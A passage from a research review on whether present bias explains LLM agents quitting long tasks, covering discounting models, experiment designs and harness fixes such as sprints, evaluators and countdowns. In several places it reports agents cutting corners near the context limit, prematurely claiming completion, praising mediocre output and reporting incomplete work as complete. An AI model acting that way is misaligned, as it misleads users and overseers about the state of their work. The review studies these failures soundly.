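Both agents stop at step 10, but only the second reverses its earlier plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites proofs that exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such a reversal, if the agent always measures delay from the present.

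Developers could in principle train an agent with a different discount curve. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built a reinforcement learning agent that discounts rewards hyperbolically. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out that with k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's value, while the tenth removes only an eleventh of what is left. They object that Fedus and colleagues' agent is time-inconsistent. Their own version, which accounts for the time since the start, did better on Atari video games.

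An agent with a hyperbolic discount curve can therefore still keep to its plan, but only if it keeps measuring every delay from the start of the run, which makes its discounting depend on its age. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) analyses agents of this type in general. Designers of such agents usually treat inconsistency as a fault to remove, and none of the training methods for LLM agents described above is designed to introduce it. Many of these methods give every step of a run the same credit, so they don't discount at all.

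Uncertainty about when a run will end can produce hyperbolic discounting, but it would also make an agent more patient as the run continued, so it can't explain why the agent would abandon a task it had been willing to start. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that a discount function can also describe when a process is likely to end. The weight at a given delay is then the probability that the process is still running. If an agent doesn't know how often the harness cuts runs off, this weight can take the hyperbolic form 1/(1 + kt). But an agent that has already run for 100 steps has reason to think cut-offs are rare. With k = 0.01, it would give a reward 20 steps away a weight of 0.83 at the start and 0.91 after 100 steps.

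The only remaining possible source of a β is imitation of human writing about impatience, and answers to questionnaires are too unstable to establish one from it. Of the seven premises, this one matters most to present bias and has the least support from training.

### Plans that stay in the context

Like the β–δ agent, an LLM agent can change its plan at every step. But the β–δ agent has no written record of its earlier intentions, while an LLM agent often writes a plan at the start, which stays in the context window unless compaction removes it. Following that plan could protect the agent from present bias.

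In Skalse and Abate's gym example, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 one period later, and the benefit one period after that is 30. An agent with the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t) initially values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but when it is time to exercise, it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1. A naive agent therefore joins but doesn't exercise, while a sophisticated agent foresees the change and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, which keeps the ranking it had at the start, so it joins and exercises. An LLM agent that carried out its written plan would be resolute, and its present bias would have no effect after the first step.

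Agents often depart from the plans they write. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then work step by step with the plan in view. A run passed if it carried out every checkable step in the planned order, with any number of extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. On web tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed 59% of plans with four or five steps, 18% of those with eight to ten and 5% of longer ones. This drop is steeper than the extra steps alone would produce. If each step were as likely to be followed as in the four- and five-step plans, about 35% of nine-step plans would have passed.

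Plans supplied by the harness have a similarly uneven effect. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of coding agents fixing software bugs. The standard plan was to find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, repair the code and check the repair. Devstral-small usually followed this order, while GPT-5 mini often skipped writing the test. On a harder benchmark, compliance fell by 13% on average, and agents gave up early on writing such tests. Liu and colleagues suspect that the causes include crowded context windows, habits from training and a focus on short-term reward.

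Departing from a plan is often sensible, so a focus on short-term reward is not necessarily present bias. The agent wrote its plan before it had seen the code, and each error message may give it a reason to change the plan. Oota and colleagues also find that agents often just react to the latest observation. The model's naive agent instead compares complete routes to the goal at every step and expects to follow the best one. An agent that looks only at the next action has no such expectation about its later behaviour, so it can't make the naive agent's mistake.

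To-do lists are better evidence of intention, because the agent writes them itself and can update them as it learns. Cursor penalised Composer 2 during training for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. If an agent still considered an item necessary and had budget left when it stopped, the list would nearly prove that it had changed its mind. A researcher could also ask the agent at regular intervals how much it expected to do in the next ten steps, and compare the answers with what it did, which a naive agent would overestimate every time.

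### Whether an agent can procrastinate

Akagi and colleagues justify the premise that work is harder in bursts with everyday examples. Exercising for an hour a day for ten days is less demanding than exercising for ten hours in one day, and writing three pages of a thesis a day is easier than writing 30 at once. Both examples depend on people getting tired and recovering with rest.

An LLM agent often needs less processing to do work in a burst than to spread it over many steps. If the context holds 50,000 tokens, the model processes that text ten times to make ten edits in separate steps, but only once to make them all in one step. Caching reduces the price of rereading but not the number of turns. Cursor found that Composer 2 learned to make several tool calls at once when trained with a length penalty. The penalty's cost curve also flattens, while the progress task requires a cost curve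 that gets steeper, with α above 1.

Bursts may still make the work harder in another way. An agent that rewrites ten files before running a test may have more trouble locating its mistakes, and it can only write a limited amount in one step. Larger steps therefore probably take more work per file above some size. Nobody appears to have measured α for an LLM agent, and its value could differ between tasks.

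The assumption that waiting brings an immediate benefit is a more serious difficulty. A person who puts off a chore gets a free evening, but an agent that puts off file 25 still has to do something else in that step, and any penalty on turns or tokens applies to that too. Human procrastination may therefore have no counterpart in agents. The closest behavior is doing easy work first and leaving the hard parts for later, but the easy work is still progress if the task requires it.

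An agent that gains nothing by waiting doesn't pile up work for itself, which is what makes the agent in the progress task quit. Present bias can then cause a midway quit only if the task itself gets harder, and Kleinberg and Oren's rule implies how much harder. When the agent must complete a fixed series of steps, it can start and then quit at a given step only if

(1/β − 1) × the cost of that step > the cost of the work already done,

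where the first step counts at 1/β times its cost. This follows from comparing the smallest reward that gets the agent to start with the reward it would need to continue.

In the booking task, suppose every step so far has taken the same effort and β is 0.7. Present bias would make the agent quit after 120 steps only if the next step took more than 281 times as much effort as an ordinary one. Treating a whole file as one step changes little, because file 25 would still have to take more than 57 times as much effort as an ordinary file. The agent could quit after the first step if the second took only about 3.3 times as much effort. In a task with a fixed amount of work, present bias is therefore a more plausible reason for quitting in the first few steps than for quitting halfway.

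### Work that comes undone

Progress can fall in almost any programming task. Suppose the agent in the booking task changes a shared date function to make file 25 work, and the change breaks ten files it had already converted. The number of finished files drops from 24 to 14, and at five steps per file, the remaining work rises from 80 steps to 130.

Ma and colleagues measure such setbacks directly. After every turn in training, they rerun the checks that decide whether the task is complete and record the share that pass. A turn that undoes a passed check gets a negative reward. In one example, a user asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. One attempt only reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete, so it passes none of the checks. Another moves the alarm and turns off one of the other two, but leaves the last one on.

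The progress task cannot represent setbacks, because its formulas assign an infinite cost to moving backwards. An agent that quits after breaking ten files may be responding reasonably to the setback. A researcher who fitted the model without recording the setback would attribute the quitting to impatience and underestimate β.

Akagi and colleagues also assume that effort always produces progress. An LLM agent may spend its first 20 steps reading files, and Ma and colleagues' measure stays at zero during that time. In the closed-form model, a slow start is a sign of present bias, so careful preparation would look like procrastination. These problems are smaller in tasks whose parts can't damage one another, such as answering a list of unrelated questions. The formulas are most likely to hold for such tasks, though these are less like the long projects that users want agents to complete.

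### Stopping as a choice

The harness largely determines whether the end of a run reflects a decision by the model. Under a common rule, which *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) also applies to robots, any response without a tool call ends the run, so a model can end it by accident. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the harness instead prompts the model to continue after a turn with no valid action and counts that turn against a budget of 20. The run ends only when the model signals completion, the budget runs out, or the program has passed its check and the model has submitted it. Researchers can therefore remove most accidental endings by requiring an explicit signal.

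Even an explicit signal may not mean that the agent compared going on with stopping. The LLM generates text by sampling, and it may just have a small chance of producing a closing message at every step. This hardly matters for the weaker claim, that the β–δ model fits, as long as the chance of stopping responds to the work left and the reward. A researcher can check by telling the agent that a finished job is worth more, or that less work remains, and counting how often it stops. If neither changes that rate, the β–δ model is the wrong tool, because all its predictions depend on costs and rewards.

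### A mechanism or a fit

Few of the model's assumptions hold firmly enough to support the claim that the present-bias parameter β describes a mechanism inside LLM agents. A fitted β could still be useful for predicting their behavior. But stopping times alone don't determine β, because nobody knows what finishing is worth to the agent.

In the four-step progress task with a goal of 10 and α = 2, an agent with β = 0.25 and a reward of 50 quits after two steps, and so does an agent with β = 0.4 and a reward of 35. To get them to finish, a manager would have to multiply the first agent's reward by about 3.4 but only double the second's. The agents work at different paces, completing 18% and 26% of the work before they quit, but an LLM agent's pace also depends on reading and repairs.

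Skalse and Abate prove a more general limit on what behaviour can reveal about rewards. If an agent doesn't discount exponentially, several sets of rewards may explain everything it does, even when a researcher knows its discount function and can observe it indefinitely. Some of these sets would lead to different choices under another discount function. With LLM agents, researchers know neither the rewards nor the discount function, so even more combinations of the two could fit the behaviour.

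A β fitted to one benchmark may not predict an agent's behavior under a different step limit, grader or order of work. Similarly, an observer who assumed that the game-playing agent was seeking coins would have predicted its path correctly on every level until someone moved the coin. Adding checkpoints or new deadlines also changes the conditions, so a good fit to past runs isn't enough to show that either would keep an agent working.

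## Can a measured present bias predict which agents quit?

A test of present bias should measure each agent's β in one setting and check whether it predicts which agents will abandon tasks in another, because a good fit to past runs is not enough. Nobody appears to have done this for LLM agents. Economists have long tried to estimate β from people's behavior, and their work shows which data could support such a test.

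### Timing alone does not reveal β

The easiest data to collect are the times at which agents stop. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that similar data about people contain no information about β without further assumptions. They study someone who has to do a task once before a deadline. The burden of the task varies randomly from day to day, and the researcher sees only when the person does it.

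In their example, a person has ten days to pay a parking fine and loses another $5 by missing the deadline. They compare an unbiased person with a present-biased one (β = 0.7) for whom paying is usually less trouble, though the amount of trouble varies more from day to day. Both leave the payment to the last day slightly more than half the time. On any given day, their chances of paying differ by less than one percentage point.

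A smaller example shows why. Suppose an agent has to do a chore today or tomorrow, and on each day the chore takes either 2 or 8 units of effort, with equal probability. The expected effort of waiting is 5, which an agent with β = 0.7 perceives as 3.5. This agent does the chore today if it takes 2 units and waits if it takes 8. Any agent with β above 0.4 does the same, including an unbiased one.

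Heidhues and Strack show more generally that if the chance of doing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, any β can fit the record perfectly, given a suitable distribution of costs. This is true for both fully naive and fully sophisticated people, even if the researcher knows δ and the exact probability of acting on each day. Running an LLM agent ten thousand times on the same task would therefore not be enough to identify its β.

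Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs, but the assumption can determine the result. In another of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person is unbiased (β = 1) and the researcher knows the true mean and spread of the payoffs. The estimated β still ranges from 0.56 to 0.82, depending on the assumed shape.

These results are about when people complete a short task, but the same ambiguity arises when an agent abandons a long one. The agent may have quit because its β is low or because a step was unusually burdensome.

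More informative data would help. Heidhues and Strack consider a researcher who also learns, in every period, how much the person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. Near the deadline, this option loses value quickly if the person is waiting for an easy day, and more slowly if the person is present-biased. For an unbiased person with δ known to be 1, five periods of such data are consistent with any β between 0.82 and 1.28, while 20 periods give a close estimate. If δ is unknown, even 20 periods can't rule out a β of 0.84.

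### β and δ are hard to separate

A researcher can learn more by watching a series of choices that each affect later options. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov analyse such data for sophisticated agents in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2020, posted in 2025). They first prove that any pair of β and δ can explain all the choices if the researcher can freely assume how much the agent likes each action.

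To narrow down the values of β and δ, the researcher needs pairs of situations where the current action takes the same effort but what comes later differs. For an LLM agent, these could be two tasks with the same next file and different amounts of work after it. With at least three periods and two such pairs, the data usually leave only a few possible combinations of β and δ.

In practice, separate estimates of β and δ remain poor. Abbring and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with a million agents making choices over three periods, with β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50. The estimates of the product βδ were close to the true value of 0.40, but the separate estimates of β and δ were spread along the curve βδ = 0.40. When they fitted an exponential model to the same kind of data, they got δ = 0.40, so the present bias looked like impatience.

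The product βδ alone is not enough to predict quitting. In a four-step progress task with α = 2, an agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 never quits midway, while an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 has the same product but quits midway for some rewards. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking directly for preference reversals, as laboratory experiments do, because a reversal distinguishes present bias from impatience.

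### From questionnaires to behaviour

Questionnaires can be designed to look for reversals, but an LLM's answers may not predict what it does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this for social preferences. Three LLMs took 15 choice tests, ten established and five new, which measure how much weight someone puts on their own payoff, another person's payoff, inequality and the environment. The same LLMs also played three games against a scripted partner, for up to five rounds. In one game, both players could take from a shared resource that might collapse.

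In the tests, the LLMs valued the other person's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight. They also put a high weight on the environment in the tests and usually a lower one in the games. Poor planning can't explain the whole gap, because it remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

Estimates from one game were more useful for predicting choices in another. Abels and colleagues gave the LLMs 23 personas with different priorities, fitted a model to each persona's choices in one game, and applied it unchanged to the other games. In most comparisons, the fitted model predicted choices at least as accurately as a benchmark that used the persona's instructions and assumed optimal play.

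The personas probably made this easier, since the agent received the same instructions in every game. For agents without personas, Abels and colleagues report that the tests failed to predict the games, but not whether one game predicted another. They also used only one wording for each game and persona, and their model includes a plain discount factor but no present bias. The study therefore gives a reason to distrust a β from a questionnaire, and some hope for a β measured in work similar to the tasks to be predicted.

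A more direct reason to distrust a measured β is that the model could be drawing on published research on people. In a conversation reproduced by Mazyaki and colleagues, a model explained that it had recognised a question about waiting for a payment as a test of discounting and estimated a typical human answer. It also mentioned Laibson's research. Such explanations may not reflect how the model really produced its answer.

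### Measuring β with work

Experiments on people offer a better template. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 participants chose over seven weeks how many tedious transcriptions to do at various wages. Some choices were for immediate work and others for later dates. Participants chose 10% to 12% less work when it was immediate, which gave an estimated β of 0.83. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) found more present bias in choices about work than in choices about money.

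The calculation is simple if doing e units of work takes e^α effort, each unit earns w, the pay comes later and δ = 1. When someone chooses work for a later date, β applies equally to the effort and the pay, so it has no effect on the choice. When the work is immediate, β applies only to the pay. This gives

amount chosen for now / amount chosen for later = β^(1/(α−1)).

With α = 2, w = 20 and β = 0.8, a person chooses 10 units for later but 8 for now. The right-hand side is γ from the progress task, so the experiment measures the parameter that the closed-form model uses. Varying the pay w reveals α, because α determines how much the amount of work changes with pay. For example, when α = 2, doubling the pay doubles the work. Comparing choices for two future dates reveals δ.

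#### Adapting the experiment to LLM agents

The tasks used with humans are unsuitable for LLMs. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 LLMs eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, including transcription of distorted text. All the LLMs added three numbers correctly every time, and GPT-5.4, one of the two most accurate overall, cost about one cent per answer. Promising payment for correct answers had no detectable effect.

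Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found the same with rewards tailored to each model. They had seven LLMs choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives or funding various policies, and the choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes. They then promised a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome if the model's essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the model was directly instructed to try hard, judges preferred its text 76.8% of the time.

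An experimenter therefore can't assume that a promised reward motivates the agent. The experimenter could instead state how much the user values each unit of work, since the models respond to instructions, but the experiment would then partly test how well the agent follows instructions. The experimenter could also train an open model on tasks with known rewards, but the results would apply only to that model.

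Suppose an agent checks supplier invoices in batches over several sessions. Each batch takes several tool calls, and the points count only at the end of the job. At the start of session 2, the experimenter makes many copies of the agent. Some copies choose how many batches to do immediately, and the others choose how many to do in session 3. All the copies have the same context and experience of the work, so a difference between the two groups can't come from a fuller context window or new information. The experimenter also asks the agent in session 1 how many batches it wants to do in session 2, and compares the answer with its choice when session 2 begins.

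Copying an LLM agent also lets the experimenter carry out every choice. Experiments on people often use a lottery to decide which choice counts, so each choice has uncertain consequences. Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain.

A few details could distort the result:

- The reasoning setting should stay fixed. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that higher settings use far more tokens on tasks the model also solves at lower ones, and that turning reasoning off can make runs longer.
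- The analysis has to allow β above 1. In *Task completion without commitment*, 50 of 82 participants were consistent in every test, and 29 of those always did the task on the first possible day. Fitting the β–δ rule to this tendency to work early required a β above 1.
- The agent should also predict its own later choices, because the closed-form model assumes it is naive. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that people foresee only 9% to 18% of their present bias. But participants in an experiment by Cerrone and colleagues (2026) chose 14% fewer tasks and had predicted 10% fewer, so they foresaw much more of it.

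The method also needs to be checked against a known answer. The experimenter could tell some copies to count future effort and points at 60% of their value, then see whether the estimated β is near 0.6. The estimates by Abels and colleagues matched the broad priorities in their personas but often missed the exact weights, so an approximate match may be the best we can expect.

### Forecasting quits on new tasks

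The next stage uses different work, such as correcting product descriptions, with a known reward, length and deadline. The items should be independent, so that later work can't undo earlier work. In each of ten sessions, the agent chooses how many items to correct or quits, and it receives the reward only if it completes every item.

Suppose α = 2 and the goal is 10 units of work, which take 10 units of effort at an even pace. The closed-form model then makes these forecasts for two agents:

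| Reward | Agent with β = 0.4 | Agent with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never starts | Never starts |
| 12 | Quits after 4 sessions | Finishes |
| 16 | Quits after 8 sessions | Finishes |
| 20 | Quits after 9 sessions | Finishes |
| 35 | Finishes | Finishes |

Real agents will not follow the table exactly, so each forecast should be a probability. One option is to let the log-odds of quitting after t sessions be

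a + b × ln(q_t θ^α / R) + the effects of other measurements,

where q_t θ^α is the perceived cost of finishing. The researcher estimates a, b and the other effects on some tasks and tests the forecasts on the rest. A positive b would not be evidence of present bias by itself, because agents may quit more often when the reward is small whatever their β. The important comparison is between this formula with each agent's measured β and the same formula with β set to 1.

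The forecasts should also beat four simpler predictors:

- **Error rate per step.** The researcher measures it on short tasks that the agent can't quit. An agent that makes more mistakes may quit because it has more to repair.
- **Context use.** This is the share of the context window that is full at the start of each session.
- **General capability.** A single score, such as METR's time horizon, would do. If newer models are both more patient and more capable, β could seem to predict quitting only because it stands in for capability.
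- **Plain δ.** The researcher fits the effort choices again with β = 1. The resulting δ can predict which agents never start, but no midway quits.

Researchers could also include the existing questionnaire results, but these would probably predict little. The hyperbolic rate that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found for Claude and Gemini reduces a reward's value by less than 0.01% over an hour. The median answers that Erdem and Ashok collected from LLMs imply a β slightly above 1, so they predict no midway quits.

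### Results for and against present bias

The most distinctive forecast is that splitting a fixed reward can lower or raise the total an agent needs, depending on its β. In the ten-session task, the experimenter can give the whole reward at the end, or set a goal of one unit per session and give a tenth of the reward each time. An agent with β = 0.4 needs 32 if the reward comes all at the end, but only 25 in total if it comes in ten parts. An agent with β = 0.8 needs 10.2 if it comes all at the end and 12.5 if it comes in ten parts.

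| How the reward is paid | β = 0.4, total of 28 | β = 0.8, total of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | Quits after 9 sessions | Finishes |
| A tenth after each session | Finishes | Never starts |

Splitting should therefore help the first agent and hurt the second. If smaller goals only made the work easier to plan or track, both agents should benefit.

The timing of quits is weaker evidence. If the experimenter spreads rewards evenly between 10.6 and 32, about 80% of the quits by the agent with β = 0.4 should come after eight or nine sessions. A lack of late quits would count against the β–δ rule but could still be consistent with hyperbolic discounting.

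Reversals are evidence of present bias only if the agent mostly reduces the amount of work when the work becomes immediate. An agent that chooses at random will also change its plan often, but it should increase the amount of work about as often as it reduces it.

| Measurement | For present bias | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in advance and at the moment of work | The agent regularly chooses less work when it is immediate | The choices match, or change equally often in both directions |
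| Timing of quits | Most quits come near the deadline and move when the deadline moves | Quits come at the same step or context length whatever the deadline |
| Splitting a fixed reward | It helps agents with a low β and hurts those with a high β | It affects all agents alike, or not at all |
| Forecasts for new tasks | The measured β improves on β = 1 and the four simpler predictors | It adds nothing |

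An agent might show clear reversals in the invoice work but quit other tasks for unrelated reasons. Its present bias would then be real, but measuring it would have little practical use. If β predicted quitting among agents that showed no reversals, it would probably be measuring something else, such as how readily an agent follows instructions to work.

### How many runs and models

The calculations below use standard formulas with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The inputs are assumptions, because no study has measured how often agents quit this kind of task.

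To compare two conditions in which shares p₁ and p₂ of runs end in quitting, a researcher needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs in each. If splitting the reward reduced quitting from 30% to 20%, that would be 290 runs per condition. Runs of the same task tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than independent runs. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number rises to about 550 runs, or 55 tasks, per condition.

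The number of models is a greater obstacle. Each model has only one β, so a thousand more runs of the same model add nothing to the comparison between models. If the correlation between β and quitting is r after allowing for the four simpler predictors, the researcher needs about

(2.8 / z)² + 7 models, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between β and the quitting rate requires 33 models. Measurement errors would weaken the observed correlation, and if they reduced it to 0.37, the study would need nearly 60 models. Abels and colleagues tested three models, Zhou and Ackerman seven, and Belotti and colleagues 23. Models from the same developer also tend to behave alike, so 60 models may provide less evidence than 60 independent ones would.

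Running 60 models 200 times each would take 12,000 runs, about half as many as Khanal and colleagues did with ten models. Finding enough different models would be harder than paying for the runs. A researcher could create more variety by training copies of one open model with different discount rules. Comparing these copies would show whether changing β changes quitting, but not whether differences in β explain why ordinary agents quit.

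The effort choices are a sensible place to start because they need far fewer runs. If individual choices typically vary by 30% around their average and α is known to be 2, a researcher could measure a β of 0.8 to within about 0.06 using about 130 choices for immediate work and 130 for later work. If the agents chose the same amount of work whatever the reward, the researcher could not calculate a β and would have no reason to run the larger study.

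## Checkpoints, deadlines and reminders tried on LLM agents

Developers have tried checkpoints, deadlines, reminders and other changes to the harness without first measuring the agents' present bias (β). They mostly wanted to repair an agent's memory or catch its mistakes, so the results are only indirect evidence about present bias, though much better evidence about what keeps agents working.

### Wrapping up near the context limit

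Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) often wrapped up its work when it seemed to be running out of context window, a behaviour developers call "context anxiety". *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the AI company Cognition saw the model summarise its work and make quicker decisions near the limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of space left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, while giving very precise figures.

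Cognition switched on a mode with a million-token context window but let the model use only 200,000 tokens, and the shortcuts stopped. The usable space was no larger than in the standard version, which also points to the model's estimate of its available space as the cause. Nolan gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A false belief about the limit can make even an unbiased agent (β = 1) quit. In the four-step progress task with a goal of 10, a reward of 50 and α = 2, an agent working at an even pace has 7.5 units of progress left after the first step, which would take 18.75 units of effort over the other three. If it wrongly believes that only one step remains, it expects to need 7.5² = 56.25 units of effort, which is more than the reward, so it gives up. A present-biased agent would also keep going longer if it thought it had more time, so Cognition's result doesn't rule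 out present bias, but it can be explained without it.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own coding harness. It reports in an engineering post on long-running application development that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history and could still wrap up early. Context resets worked better because each new agent started with an empty window, but they made every run slower and more complicated and used extra tokens.

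Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer wrapped up early in the same harness, and that the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic replaced them with one continuous session and automatic compaction. Newer models still stop early, but not necessarily because of the context limit. GPT-6 Astra, for example, prematurely claimed to have finished when its context window was probably almost empty.

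### Feature lists, sprints and separate evaluators

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes two other ways in which Claude failed to finish large applications. Early in a project, the agent tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through. In the next session, it found a half-built, undocumented feature and spent much of its time getting the basic application working again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features existed and declare the job done.

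Neither pattern looks like present bias. An agent in the progress task leaves too much of the work for later, whereas Claude attempted too much at once. The session that declared the job done hadn't seen the earlier work and had no list of what was missing, so even a perfectly patient agent could have made the same mistake.

Anthropic's solution was to have agents write down the missing information. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) summarises the design. An initial agent creates a list of features, a progress file and a version history of the code. In each later session, a coding agent does a limited amount of work, tests it in a browser and leaves the code in a clean state for the next session.

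The later engineering post describes a second cause of unfinished work. When Anthropic asked agents to judge their own output, the agents confidently praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. Anthropic therefore split the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would.

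The generator built one feature at a time in sprints, each ending in a fairly strict form of verified checkpoint. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to check it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a written "sprint contract". The contract for a level editor, for example, had 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator graded the work on several scales. If any score fell below that scale's minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults.

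Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by asking Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked finished, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. The full harness, which cost over 20 times as much, planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a playable game, although one level had a wall too high to jump.

This test covered one task, and the harness changed the specification, the size of the work units and the checking all at once. Anthropic learned more by removing parts one at a time with the next model, Opus 4.6. The generator still worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. When Anthropic removed the planner, the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features.

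The evaluator was an unnecessary expense for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still caught unfinished parts of harder work. Anthropic asked for a music production program in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the recording button switched on and off but recorded nothing. Newer models had largely stopped wrapping up near the context limit but still reported incomplete work as complete, so the two problems probably have different causes.

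### Whether agents know how long they have worked

A deadline can influence an agent only if the agent has some idea of the time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text. The median prediction was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The predictions of two small open models did not correlate significantly with the true times.

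The models' estimates were no better after they had finished the tasks. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8 seconds, but on longer tasks with tools, it estimated "30 seconds" for runs of ten minutes. GPT-5 was also poor at judging which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task was quicker, it chose correctly only twice, apparently because it judged by how difficult the tasks sounded.

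Newer agents are better at judging time, mainly because they can read a clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks, each in its developer's own harness. Their forecasts of how long a run would take were still typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median run took 13, 6 and 10 minutes, respectively.

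On 23 of the tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents afterwards how long they had worked. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the full record of the run, and by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, such as how long each command had taken. The other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6 without these clues.

Overestimating the work could deter an agent in a different way from present bias. In the progress task, an agent that thinks every step takes three times the true effort acts as though the reward were a third as large. An agent without present bias would then refuse more tasks but never quit one midway. If it learned the true effort as it worked, the rest of the task would seem easier than it had expected, giving it more reason to continue.

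Agents make the opposite mistake about tokens. In the budget study by Lin and colleagues, models underestimated the tokens they still needed more often than they overestimated them, in all 20 combinations of model and task environment. On runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions began to reflect the failure only in the last fifth. An agent that continues with a hopeless task has the reverse of the abandonment problem. These results may differ from the time forecasts because of the units, the models or the tasks, since Lin and colleagues tested older models on other work.

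#### What timestamps change

Showing agents the time doesn't ensure that they use it well. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which an agent had looked something up and the user later asked about it again. The right response depends on the delay. A share price from an hour ago needs checking again, but a published regulation probably doesn't. The researchers compared the choices of 18 models with people's judgements about whether the agent should use its tool again or answer from what it already knew.

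Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, compared with 50% for random choices. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models used their tools more often when given timestamps, including in cases where people thought this unnecessary. Timestamps appeared in the Qwen3 models' written reasoning less than 4% of the time.

A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few of the other models. Cheng and colleagues got large gains in small open models by training them on the human judgements. All these models are now old, and the decisions were about outdated information, not when to stop. Still, the results suggest that giving an agent the time in its prompt may not be enough unless it has also learned how to use that information.

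### Deadlines and requested working times

The best experiment on visible deadlines is in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026). Two copies of a model negotiated a job offer, including salary, holidays and start date. They had four, five or six minutes, and each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud. In one condition the agents learned the limit only at the start, while in another every message also showed how many seconds remained.

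Showing GPT-5.1-chat-latest a countdown of the time left raised the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. Offers were about equally generous with and without the countdown, but agents that saw it were far more likely to accept them. When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of minutes, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time. It could clearly negotiate, but it did not adjust to a time limit without a countdown.

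Sehgal and colleagues then tried other ways of drawing attention to the time. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of deals compared with stating the limit once. The countdown has two figures because the researchers repeated it alongside each of the other two methods.

| Model | Limit repeated in every message | Agent told to keep track of time | Time left shown in every message |
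|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +28 and +27 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +34 | +21 and +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 | −2 | +9 and +19 |

Repeating the original limit helped little, so the agents needed more than a reminder that a deadline existed. But they didn't always need exact figures, since telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency worked better than the countdown.

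In the β–δ model, the agent always knows how much time is left, so a countdown would add no new information. The gains are consistent with agents that either don't track the time or don't act on it without a prompt. But the gains are weak evidence against present bias, because negotiating involves little work that an agent could put off.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko came closer to testing long tasks. They removed the usual time limits and asked agents to work for the whole of a set period, from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task with three different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

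| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |
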